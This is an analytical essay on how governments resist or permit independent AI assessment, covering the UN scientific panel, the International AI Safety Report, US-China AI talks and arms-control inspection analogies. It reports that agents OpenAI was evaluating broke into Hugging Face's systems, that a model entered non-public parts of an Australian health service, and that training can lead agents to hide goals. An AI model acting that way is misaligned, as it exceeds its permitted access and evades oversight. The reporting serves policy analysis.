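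OpenAI's quick deal fits this account. Anthropic fits less well, because it kept the disputed safeguards and lost the work. Gregory adds that Anthropic scrapped binding principles in its main safety policy during the dispute. But the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their promises to pause development, and that some companies cited competitors. Competition might therefore have led Anthropic to scrap its principles even without government pressure.

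The Pentagon can also argue that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the army uses its tools. That argument would justify choosing another supplier, but is a weaker reason for labelling the company a security risk and ordering every federal agency to stop using its models. The export-control order that briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June is harder to see as punishment, because OpenAI's latest model later faced similar restrictions.

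Gregory's argument becomes circular if it is used to show that a government's political system explains its resistance. He writes that the Trump administration "follows the authoritarian playbook", and part of his evidence is that it coerces companies. If a government counts as authoritarian because it coerces companies, its authoritarianism can't also explain the coercion. Any government that buys a lot of AI could apply the same pressure, whether or not it holds free elections.

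### Five governments at five steps

The table gives a telling example for each government at each step, and the explanation that fits it best. These explanations are judgements, and officials in one country can have several motives at once.

| | Access | Testing | Publication | Debate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Regulators can inspect chatbots, but outsiders can't get police records. *Fear for control* | State institutes test companies' models, and outsiders can test downloadable ones. *Little resistance* | CAICT removes most company names, while Concordia AI prints them. *Protecting companies* | Censors deleted Lao Dongyan's posts on surveillance. *Fear for control* | Regulators act fast on forbidden content but needn't act on severe risks. *Fear for control, perhaps the race* |
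| Gulf states | Assessors have no safe way to get police camera records. *Fear for control* | Saudi bodies assess themselves, while the UAE accepts checks on G42. *Fear for control* | The results of the G42 checks stay private. *Protecting companies or fear for control* | Emirati prosecutors used Ahmed Mansoor's messages to rights groups as evidence. *Fear for control* | Saudi AI principles carry no fines. *Protecting companies or fear for control* |
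| India | Officials can refuse personal data, and security agencies are largely exempt. *Unclear* | The safety institute can't demand models, and the law limits foreign grants. *Lack of capacity, distrust of foreign money* | The voting machine study stayed public. *Little resistance* | Critics speak openly, but police arrested Hari Prasad over the machine. *Mostly little resistance* | The IT ministry dropped its permission rule when startups complained. *Protecting companies* |
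| EU members | Police systems go in a closed register, and most requests for welfare models fail. *Fear of embarrassment, security* | France's benefits agency never tested its model for bias. *Lack of skill or data* | Newspapers print error rates without permission. *Little resistance* | Debate is mostly free, but Hungary investigated critics until 2026. *Fear for control in Hungary* | A Dutch court stopped SyRI, and Sweden's agency dropped its model. *Little lasting resistance* |
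| United States | The maker of the COMPAS sentencing tool keeps its method secret. *Protecting companies* | CAISI tests Chinese models quickly. *Little resistance, helped by the race* | The White House withholds its framework. *The race, protecting companies* | Critics publish and sue freely. *Little resistance* | The government punished Anthropic for keeping its safeguards. *Fear for control* |

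The political system makes the most difference to public debate. An assessor who publishes an embarrassing result about the police risks censorship in China and prison in the UAE, while in Sweden or the United States she can expect public disagreement and perhaps a lawsuit. The political system makes much less difference to access, because officials in all five places withhold information about the AI systems they use, sometimes to protect a supplier and sometimes to protect themselves.

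After Hungary's election, too, it became safer to criticise the police's facial recognition cameras before it became any easier to find out how often the cameras were wrong.

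## International scientific reports and who approves them

Governments that won't let outsiders test their police cameras have still helped with international reports on the dangers of AI. China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE named advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and experts from China, India and the UAE sit on a new United Nations panel. These reports are less threatening than an audit because their writers review published research and don't ask a ministry for its records. Who picks the writers and who approves the text also affect how much the writers can tell the public.

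### Scientists write, governments advise

Leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared account of what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the resulting report. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to a group of senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations, and an Expert Advisory Panel that governments had nominated.

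Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN named that panel's members. None of them could block a finding, because the panel gave "technical feedback only" and Bengio's writing team had full discretion over the content. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* summarises the project's rules, which require the writers to acknowledge where experts disagree and why. An objection backed by evidence might therefore lead them to describe the disagreement without removing the finding.

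Naming an adviser commits a government to very little, which probably made it easier to join. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The Emirati company G42 was a reviewer, Andrew Yao was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was a writer. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, contributed a foreword about global AI safety. That same month, his government hosted a summit whose declaration didn't use the word "safety".

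The United States isn't listed among the countries that named advisers for the report, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it, and many of its writers work at American universities. The American government's absence therefore reduced the report's political weight more than its expertise.

A government that dislikes the findings can still point to Britain's large role in the project. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and the British state owns the copyright. Nearly all the writers work in North America or Europe. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but a Chinese or Indian official could fairly ask why Britain should host the international report on AI risk.

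### A panel that governments appoint

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose 40 of them for their expertise and to balance regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No country may have more than two members.

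The Assembly then had to appoint the panel's 40 members, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. United Nations records show that the Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 member states didn't vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

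The two Chinese members are Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and heads Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Song Haitao, who leads a Shanghai AI research institute with ties to Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Both understand how companies and laboratories build AI systems, but unlike Lao Dongyan, neither became known for studying surveillance. India's member, Balaraman Ravindran, chaired the committee that drafted his country's AI guidelines. The United States also has two nationals on the panel, despite its vote.

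Panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity and have to disclose conflicts of interest. Governments can't edit what they write, because the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Scientists write the text in both designs, although the Assembly chose this panel's members and set the limits of their subject. A government that dislikes a finding would have to wait until 2029 and argue against reappointing the members who wrote it.

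The panel published its first report in July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The report covers seven areas, from scientific progress to human rights and democracy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the result as a broad consensus that doesn't require every member to endorse every point. Its members, who include experts from China, Russia and Iran, agreed to warn that concentrated AI capabilities "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability".

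In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a shorter brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that the immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel criticised the handling of a real incident at a named American company, though it didn't predict a severe loss of control. The US government had no formal way to stop the brief's publication.

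Agreement between the UN panel and the Safety Report shouldn't count as two separate confirmations. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Two other panel members were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel cites the report as evidence.

### What line-by-line approval removed from a climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments much more control over wording. Scientists write its long reports, and delegates from up to 195 governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that contradict the full report, but they can't stop delegates from deleting a true sentence.

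In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The draft included figures showing how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Several developing countries objected to this grouping, which drew attention to fast-growing emissions in middle-income countries and might have influenced negotiations over who should cut emissions. Delegates removed the figures from the summary. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had also deleted almost 75 percent of the text in his part of the summary. Delegates sometimes removed a sentence because only one or two countries objected to it.

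The figures deleted from the summary stayed in the full report. But few ministers read a report of more than a thousand pages, and journalists quote the summary.

In exchange, the remaining text had the agreement of oil exporters, poor countries and rich ones. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward, though not impossible, to call it foreign propaganda a year later. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at UN talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" that report.

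A rule like this would make it hard to approve statements about what states do with AI. Suppose each of 195 governments has a 1 percent chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 195, or about 14 percent. This overstates how many sentences would be lost, because the same few governments tend to object together and delegates usually soften a sentence before they delete it. But many governments, including some elected ones, are surely more than 1 percent likely to object to a sentence about police surveillance.

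Climate scientists also have an advantage over AI assessors because they can measure temperatures and carbon dioxide without a ministry's permission. If a government deletes a sentence from a report, scientists still have the data behind it. By contrast, the ministry often holds the only data on a police risk score.

### Objections from Washington and from rights groups

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When members of the UN's scientific panel on AI were up for appointment, the United States objected to the panel's existence, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

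The UN panel can't set rules, enforce standards or inspect companies, so "control" is a poor description of what it does. The American worry makes more sense as a prediction about how governments will use the panel's reports. The climate panel doesn't regulate anyone either, yet governments have built treaties on its findings. If the UN panel keeps reporting that voluntary safeguards are failing, other countries will cite it to argue for binding rules, which would apply mostly to American companies.

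Some of the UN panel's supporters are governments that would not be expected to favor independent assessment. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft supports the work of the panel and of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting where the panel presents its findings. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and quotes a clause calling for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the EU objected. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

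North Korea can sponsor a clause on human rights because neither the clause nor the panel requires it to show anyone its AI systems. Its support suggests that a government's vote for the panel is a poor predictor of how it would treat an independent assessor in its own country, though it is no reason to doubt the panel's scientists.

China has set up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Ethiopia, Venezuela and Cameroon, and describes the organisation as a push to shape technology governance outside the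 UN system. Guterres still attended the signing. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

Rights groups worry about who will be excluded from the new body. Only states signed the agreement, and critics had already raised the same worry about the 2023 initiative. The body's declared aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair and to promote cooperation. China has also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, which may be very useful to engineers there. But Xinhua's accounts of the founding agreement mention no role for independent experts, whereas the UN panel has a journalist as co-chair and the Global Dialogue admits civil society.

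Britain's alternative, a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, is at an earlier stage, and no country has signed it yet. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November 2026, and Britain will pursue it when it chairs the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

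The G20 includes China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, so the compact could reach governments that disagree on most other AI policy. Most of them could probably accept independent checks on companies. If the checks also covered police and intelligence systems, Britain would struggle to get even its European partners to agree, because they fought to exempt such systems from the EU's AI Act.

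### What the scientists can examine

The Safety Report is best suited to frontier safety. Its second edition covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control, as well as crime, jobs and human autonomy. After consultations, Bengio's team narrowed it to "emerging risks" from general-purpose AI and dropped bias, privacy and other subjects covered in the first edition. Rotterdam's welfare model would fall outside this scope, both because it wasn't a general-purpose system and because its main fault was bias. The team could widen the scope again without asking a government, although some governments might then withdraw their advisers.

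The resolution that created the UN panel bars it from dealing with military AI, so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. The panel is free to study how police, welfare offices and censors use AI, because they aren't military.

The panel's first report discusses AI surveillance and election interference in general terms. The panel writes that AI surveillance allows monitoring of whole populations and "enhanced societal control by governments and businesses", but doesn't name a government in that passage. It also describes robocalls that imitated the voice of "a sitting Head of State" to discourage people from voting, without identifying him as Joe Biden. It does name the United States and China when comparing their computing power.

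Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to a related kind of discretion in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and that this supposedly neutral wording is political because policymakers will copy it. He acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm on design and deployment decisions. The September brief, which names OpenAI, partly addresses his objection where companies are concerned, but the panel has yet to publish a comparable brief about a police force.

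The report's discretion helps it reach readers in China. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, listed human rights and democracy among the report's subjects and quoted Ressa's warnings. A commentary on a Fudan University website praised the report as independent and "non-politicized". Chinese readers could therefore learn that AI surveillance threatens privacy, though not by reading about Xinjiang.

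The panel's deeper problem is a lack of evidence, which naming governments wouldn't solve. It has no right to demand records from a state. If it compared error rates in government AI today, it would find figures for Sweden's parental benefit model but nothing reliable for Dubai's cameras, and Sweden would look worse simply because it had released its data. The panel warns that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings.

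The panel could partly correct for this by reporting who refuses to provide evidence. For the brief it is considering on AI in legal and judicial systems, it could ask all 193 member states whether their courts and police measure the errors of the AI they use, whether outsiders may check the results, and where the public can read them. A table of the answers, with blanks for governments that didn't reply, would let readers distinguish a country with no known failures from one where nobody is allowed to look for them, though it wouldn't include error rates.

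## Which forms of dialogue wary governments accept

China's government seems to have given no official answer when American testers reported how easily people could misuse DeepSeek's models. Less than eight months later, it agreed to talks with the same American administration about the dangers of AI. The subject was similar, so China probably responded differently because of the format.

Wary governments care about who convenes a dialogue, who chooses the participants, what is on the agenda, what the organisers publish, and whether the results blame anyone. In the DeepSeek test, a rival government chose the testers and the questions, published detailed results and blamed a Chinese company. In the talks, China chooses its own delegation, and the public learns only what each government decides to announce.

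Diplomats classify dialogues by who attends. Officials meet each other in Track 1 talks, private experts meet in Track 2, and both groups attend Track 1.5.

### Scientists who agreed on red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track 2 meetings of senior scientists and policy experts, mostly from China and the West. Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell started them in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The group first met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and later in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

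In March 2024, the participants signed a statement in Beijing proposing five red lines. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines. The other rules would be hard to enforce without the one on deception, because a test proves little if the model can hide its abilities.

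A Chinese professor could sign the statement without much risk. Its lines concern what AI systems do rather than how governments use them, so police who use face recognition to find protesters cross none of them. The statement also gave nobody the job of deciding whether a system had crossed a line. When agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the signatories could argue about whether the agents had crossed one, but they couldn't investigate.

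The scientists asked more of governments at their later meetings. In Venice in September 2024, they called for joint preparation for AI emergencies and for developers to show that their most capable models are safe. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify.

It's hard to tell whether any of this changed policy. Xi Jinping now says that AI must always remain under human control, which is the main concern behind the red lines. But his Global AI Governance Initiative already included this principle in October 2023, five months before the Beijing statement. The dialogues may have mattered more by showing officials that Yao and other scientists they trusted shared Western colleagues' fears, though this effect would be hard to separate from that of the same scientists' advice at home.

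### Meetings in Shanghai, Delhi and the Gulf

Concordia AI, which publishes risk ratings of Chinese and foreign models, held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists Bengio, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, among the speakers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, also spoke. The forum was closer to Track 1.5 than the scientists' dialogues were, because its speakers included a UN official and a Chinese government adviser.

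The forum's topics included open weights and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Both are uncomfortable subjects for China. Chinese companies have won customers abroad by letting anyone download their models, so a speaker who argues that this is dangerous is criticising a successful national strategy. The forum still took place at a conference that Xi had opened.

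Gill, a former Indian diplomat, no longer speaks for India. Critics could speak at the independent events around the Delhi summit and at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh, but the hosts had little reason to answer them.

India and the UAE have been more forthcoming in private bargains with the United States, such as the UAE's deal over G42 and India's request for access to Anthropic's model. Both governments discussed sensitive systems with foreigners because they expected something useful in return.

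### Geneva, and two years of silence

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

People disagree about what went wrong there. Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. He recalls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent leading technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about limits on chip exports. Asia Society blames both governments for relying on generalists and says that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". McGuire was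 well placed to know who attended, but he has a reason to defend his own side. Both accounts could be true if the American experts attended but had no authority to agree to anything.

Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when Donald Trump took office, and the two governments didn't formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

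### How the talks restarted

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of what it would cover. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. China's ambassador in Washington spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

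Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism took place there. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains one sentence about AI.

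Bessent said more, telling reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The two sides kept chip exports out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Xi visited Washington a few days later, and both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had decided to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's version of the announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), still called it artificial intelligence. The two militaries also planned a separate memorandum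 on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Each government also told its own audience the limits of the talks. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated that the United States would not accept global governance of AI. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, with the American talks alongside it. A dialogue limited to exchanging views fits both positions, which may be why the two governments could agree on it so quickly.

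### What would count as an incident?

Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Nobody has said publicly what would trigger an alert. In mid-November the governments still hadn't explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

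A June 2026 case shows why the threshold matters. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a Chinese company's model did the same to an American government website, Chinese officials might see a minor testing accident, while American officials might see the first stage of an attack.

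Whether China would report the break-in depends partly on what Washington would do with the report. Suppose that if China stays silent, there is a 0.2 chance that the United States discovers the break-in and treats it as deliberate, which would be a loss of 100 for China. The expected loss from silence is then 20. A prompt warning lowers the chance to 0.05, which reduces that expected loss to 5, but adds a loss of 10 from embarrassment and revealed information. The total is 15, so China should send the warning. If China expects the White House to publish the warning and use it to justify sanctions that add a further loss of 10, the total rises to 25 and silence becomes the better choice.

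The governments could reduce this problem by promising to keep alerts confidential and not to treat them as admissions of fault. The alerts would then be less useful to the public, which might never hear about a serious accident. Requiring both governments to publish a summary after a few months might preserve some of that public benefit, but neither has announced such a rule.

### Different accounts of Shenzhen

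Bessent set out the American agenda for the next summit in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither subject.

When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global AI rules, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). These positions conflict less than they seem, because two governments can warn each other about accidents without global rules.

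The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI shouldn't act on its own in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's remark about human control but doesn't mention a military agreement.

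Bessent's two phrases also mean different things. Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a person would react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision would require someone to approve each shot, while a rule about "major" actions probably wouldn't. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

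### Which combinations governments accept

The table compares these meetings with two arrangements from earlier sections, the checks on G42 and the American tests of DeepSeek.

| Format | Convener | Who chooses participants | Agenda | What the public sees | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists and research organisations | The organisers | Catastrophic risks from AI systems | Signed statements | Nobody |
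| Shanghai safety forum | Concordia AI | Probably Concordia AI | Open weights, self-improving AI, global governance | Speakers and main points | Nobody in the listed topics |
| US–China official talks | Both governments | Each government for its own side | Shared risks, incidents, human control | Short, separate summaries | Nobody |
| Checks on G42 | Microsoft and G42, with both governments | The companies and governments | Trade rules, security, responsible AI | The terms in outline, not the results | Nobody in public |
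| American tests of DeepSeek | US Commerce Department | US Commerce Department | Capabilities, security flaws, party narratives | Detailed results | DeepSeek and the Communist Party |

China and the UAE took part in or permitted everything except the DeepSeek tests. The accepted formats differ greatly in what they publish, so secrecy can't be essential to acceptance. None of them publicly accuses the wary government of anything or examines how it treats its own citizens.

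Accusations made outside the meeting seem to be less of an obstacle. American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models about two weeks before Xi went to Washington, and he went anyway. The day after Shenzhen, Bessent again warned about "dangerous" Chinese models. Both governments apparently expect public insults and want a place to talk without them. There are few cases to judge from, though, and trade may have mattered more than the format, since the AI talks were part of a much larger tariff negotiation.

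### The conditions Chinese experts set

Several Chinese scholars welcomed the talks in May but wanted to keep them narrow. According to Wagner and Lindblad, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She suggested joint exercises, shared terminology and a way of reporting incidents, partly because one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to bring Britain, France and Russia into the agreement on nuclear weapons and turn it into detailed procedures.

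Cai Cuihong of Fudan University came closest to explaining what would make China leave a dialogue. She supported exchanging incident reports and testing methods if both sides did it, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment rules that the United States had written alone. She also objected to using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

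Reciprocity is a reasonable condition, since the United States wouldn't let Chinese inspectors write its rules either. But governments could also use it to block any test that puts one side at a disadvantage. Even a fair test would embarrass China if its models had weaker safeguards, as DeepSeek's did.

Some Chinese opinion is less hopeful. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI.

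### Is China negotiating in good faith?

McGuire argues that China uses safety talks to get access to the technology it needs to catch up, and that it sees limits on AI as a form of arms control, which it has long distrusted. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements only nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China's leaders have never had a similar scare. He thinks China would break an agreement that really constrained it, and that nobody could verify its compliance.

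He still recommends a dialogue, but one limited to safety and combined with much tighter controls on chip exports. If the American lead grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, China would have more to fear from American models and would gain more from limits on both sides.

McGuire's argument is strongest against treaties that would limit what China can build and weaker against an incident channel, where China would only have to send a warning when doing so would help it avoid a crisis. China might still send false or late warnings, but the United States would lose little by treating them with suspicion.

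The September talks are a small test of his claim about motives. China took part even though chip exports weren't on the AI agenda, and it might have refused if it cared only about chips. But He Lifeng and Bessent were also negotiating trade, so China could have hoped that goodwill on AI would help it there.

His plan for maximum pressure also has a drawback he says little about. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including through computing power rented abroad. Xi still called for cooperation, so pressure and talks can coexist for now. But Bessent reported few Chinese orders even for the chips that American rules allow, because Chinese companies were trying to build their own. If they succeed, the controls will give Washington less to bargain with. Cai adds that when each side seeks safety in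 a technological lead, both may end up less secure.

According to Asia Society, even if the American and Chinese presidents both sincerely wanted an agreement, it isn't obvious whom they would tell to carry it out. The American government's best model testers work at CAISI, which can't order a company to do anything and would be an awkward partner for China because of its reports on Chinese models. Bessent has influence with Trump but only a small staff. China hasn't given any agency clear authority to assess frontier risks either.

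### The people who aren't in the room

Yaqiu Wang accepts that the risks make some cooperation necessary, but she objects that American negotiators will hear only the state's position from the Chinese delegation. The American side brings the often conflicting demands of courts, companies, journalists and campaigners. Wang warns that if Washington takes Beijing's priorities as the full range of China's concerns, it risks strengthening a system that silences people such as Lao Dongyan.

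A defender of the talks could reply that governments have to negotiate with whoever holds power. Chinese citizens would also benefit if the two countries avoided a war over a misread computer failure, even if no one had consulted them. American critics have no role in the talks either, according to the published summaries, though they can object in the press.

But Wang's warning applies even to a narrow agenda, because official Chinese "AI safety" includes censorship. Cai's list of subjects for cooperation contains deepfake detection and content provenance (recording where content came from). These could help a bank spot a fraudster using a cloned voice, but also help police find out who made a video mocking a party leader. Negotiators who recognize this danger could limit it by sharing methods for detecting fraud without agreeing to identify authors.

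None of the Chinese proposals that Wagner and Lindblad summarise mentions police surveillance. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards suggest that either president raised the subject. An alert system for runaway models does not help a Uyghur family in Xinjiang that fears a police risk score, and the family may be worse off if foreign governments become reluctant to criticise a partner in AI safety.

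Governments can sometimes combine security talks with human rights. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, which accepted Europe's borders, as Soviet leaders wanted, but also contained promises on human rights. Soviet citizens formed groups to monitor whether their government kept those promises. The authorities imprisoned many members, but the groups' reports gave foreign governments something specific to raise at later meetings.

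The Soviet Union made that concession because it badly wanted something in return. China's AI companies want chips, but the United States has kept chips out of the AI talks, and adding surveillance to the agenda without offering anything might end the talks. Western governments could raise surveillance elsewhere, such as at the UN Human Rights Council, while the incident channel operates. Xi visited Washington so soon after the accusations against Chinese companies that China can probably tolerate more public criticism than nervous diplomats may assume, although it probably minds criticism of its police more than of its companies.

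## Sharing and checking safety information without giving up secrets

The United States and China can warn each other about AI accidents without letting anyone into a laboratory. But if they agreed to limit what their companies build, each would want proof that the other was complying, so both would have to reveal things they prefer to hide.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that countries seldom limit their weapons because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal how to attack the inspected country. Fear of cheating can't by itself explain this, because a country could remove that fear by admitting inspectors. Even when both sides would be better off with a deal, they can reach one only if some level of inspection detects violations often enough to deter them without exposing the inspected country to more risk than it will accept.

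### When inspectors see too much

By 1996, Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. The office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

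Testing a police AI system could create a similar problem. Robbers and protesters who learned what the system looks for could change their behaviour, as Dutch officials feared fraudsters would. A government that refuses the test may be hiding a high error rate, but the refusal alone doesn't prove it.

Elected governments have also refused inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They couldn't agree on aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and only inspectors could have checked what they were making. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it feared France would stop trusting British protection if the French saw the "bareness of the cupboard".

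The same chips and models can serve a hospital or an army, which makes AI more like aircraft than battleships. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to reveal more secrets in a country where the government controls the press, since visitors there could learn things that newspapers elsewhere already print. By that reasoning, the same inspection would usually reveal more secrets in China than in Denmark.

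Better-designed inspections can expose fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections might embarrass their generals but would hardly weaken the country.

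Coe and Vaynman studied only a few cases, though these include some of the most expensive arms races in history. Even a good inspection plan is useless if the governments don't want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be open to an agreement before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. Trump's rejection of global AI rules is an obstacle of this kind.

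### The inspection condition in numbers

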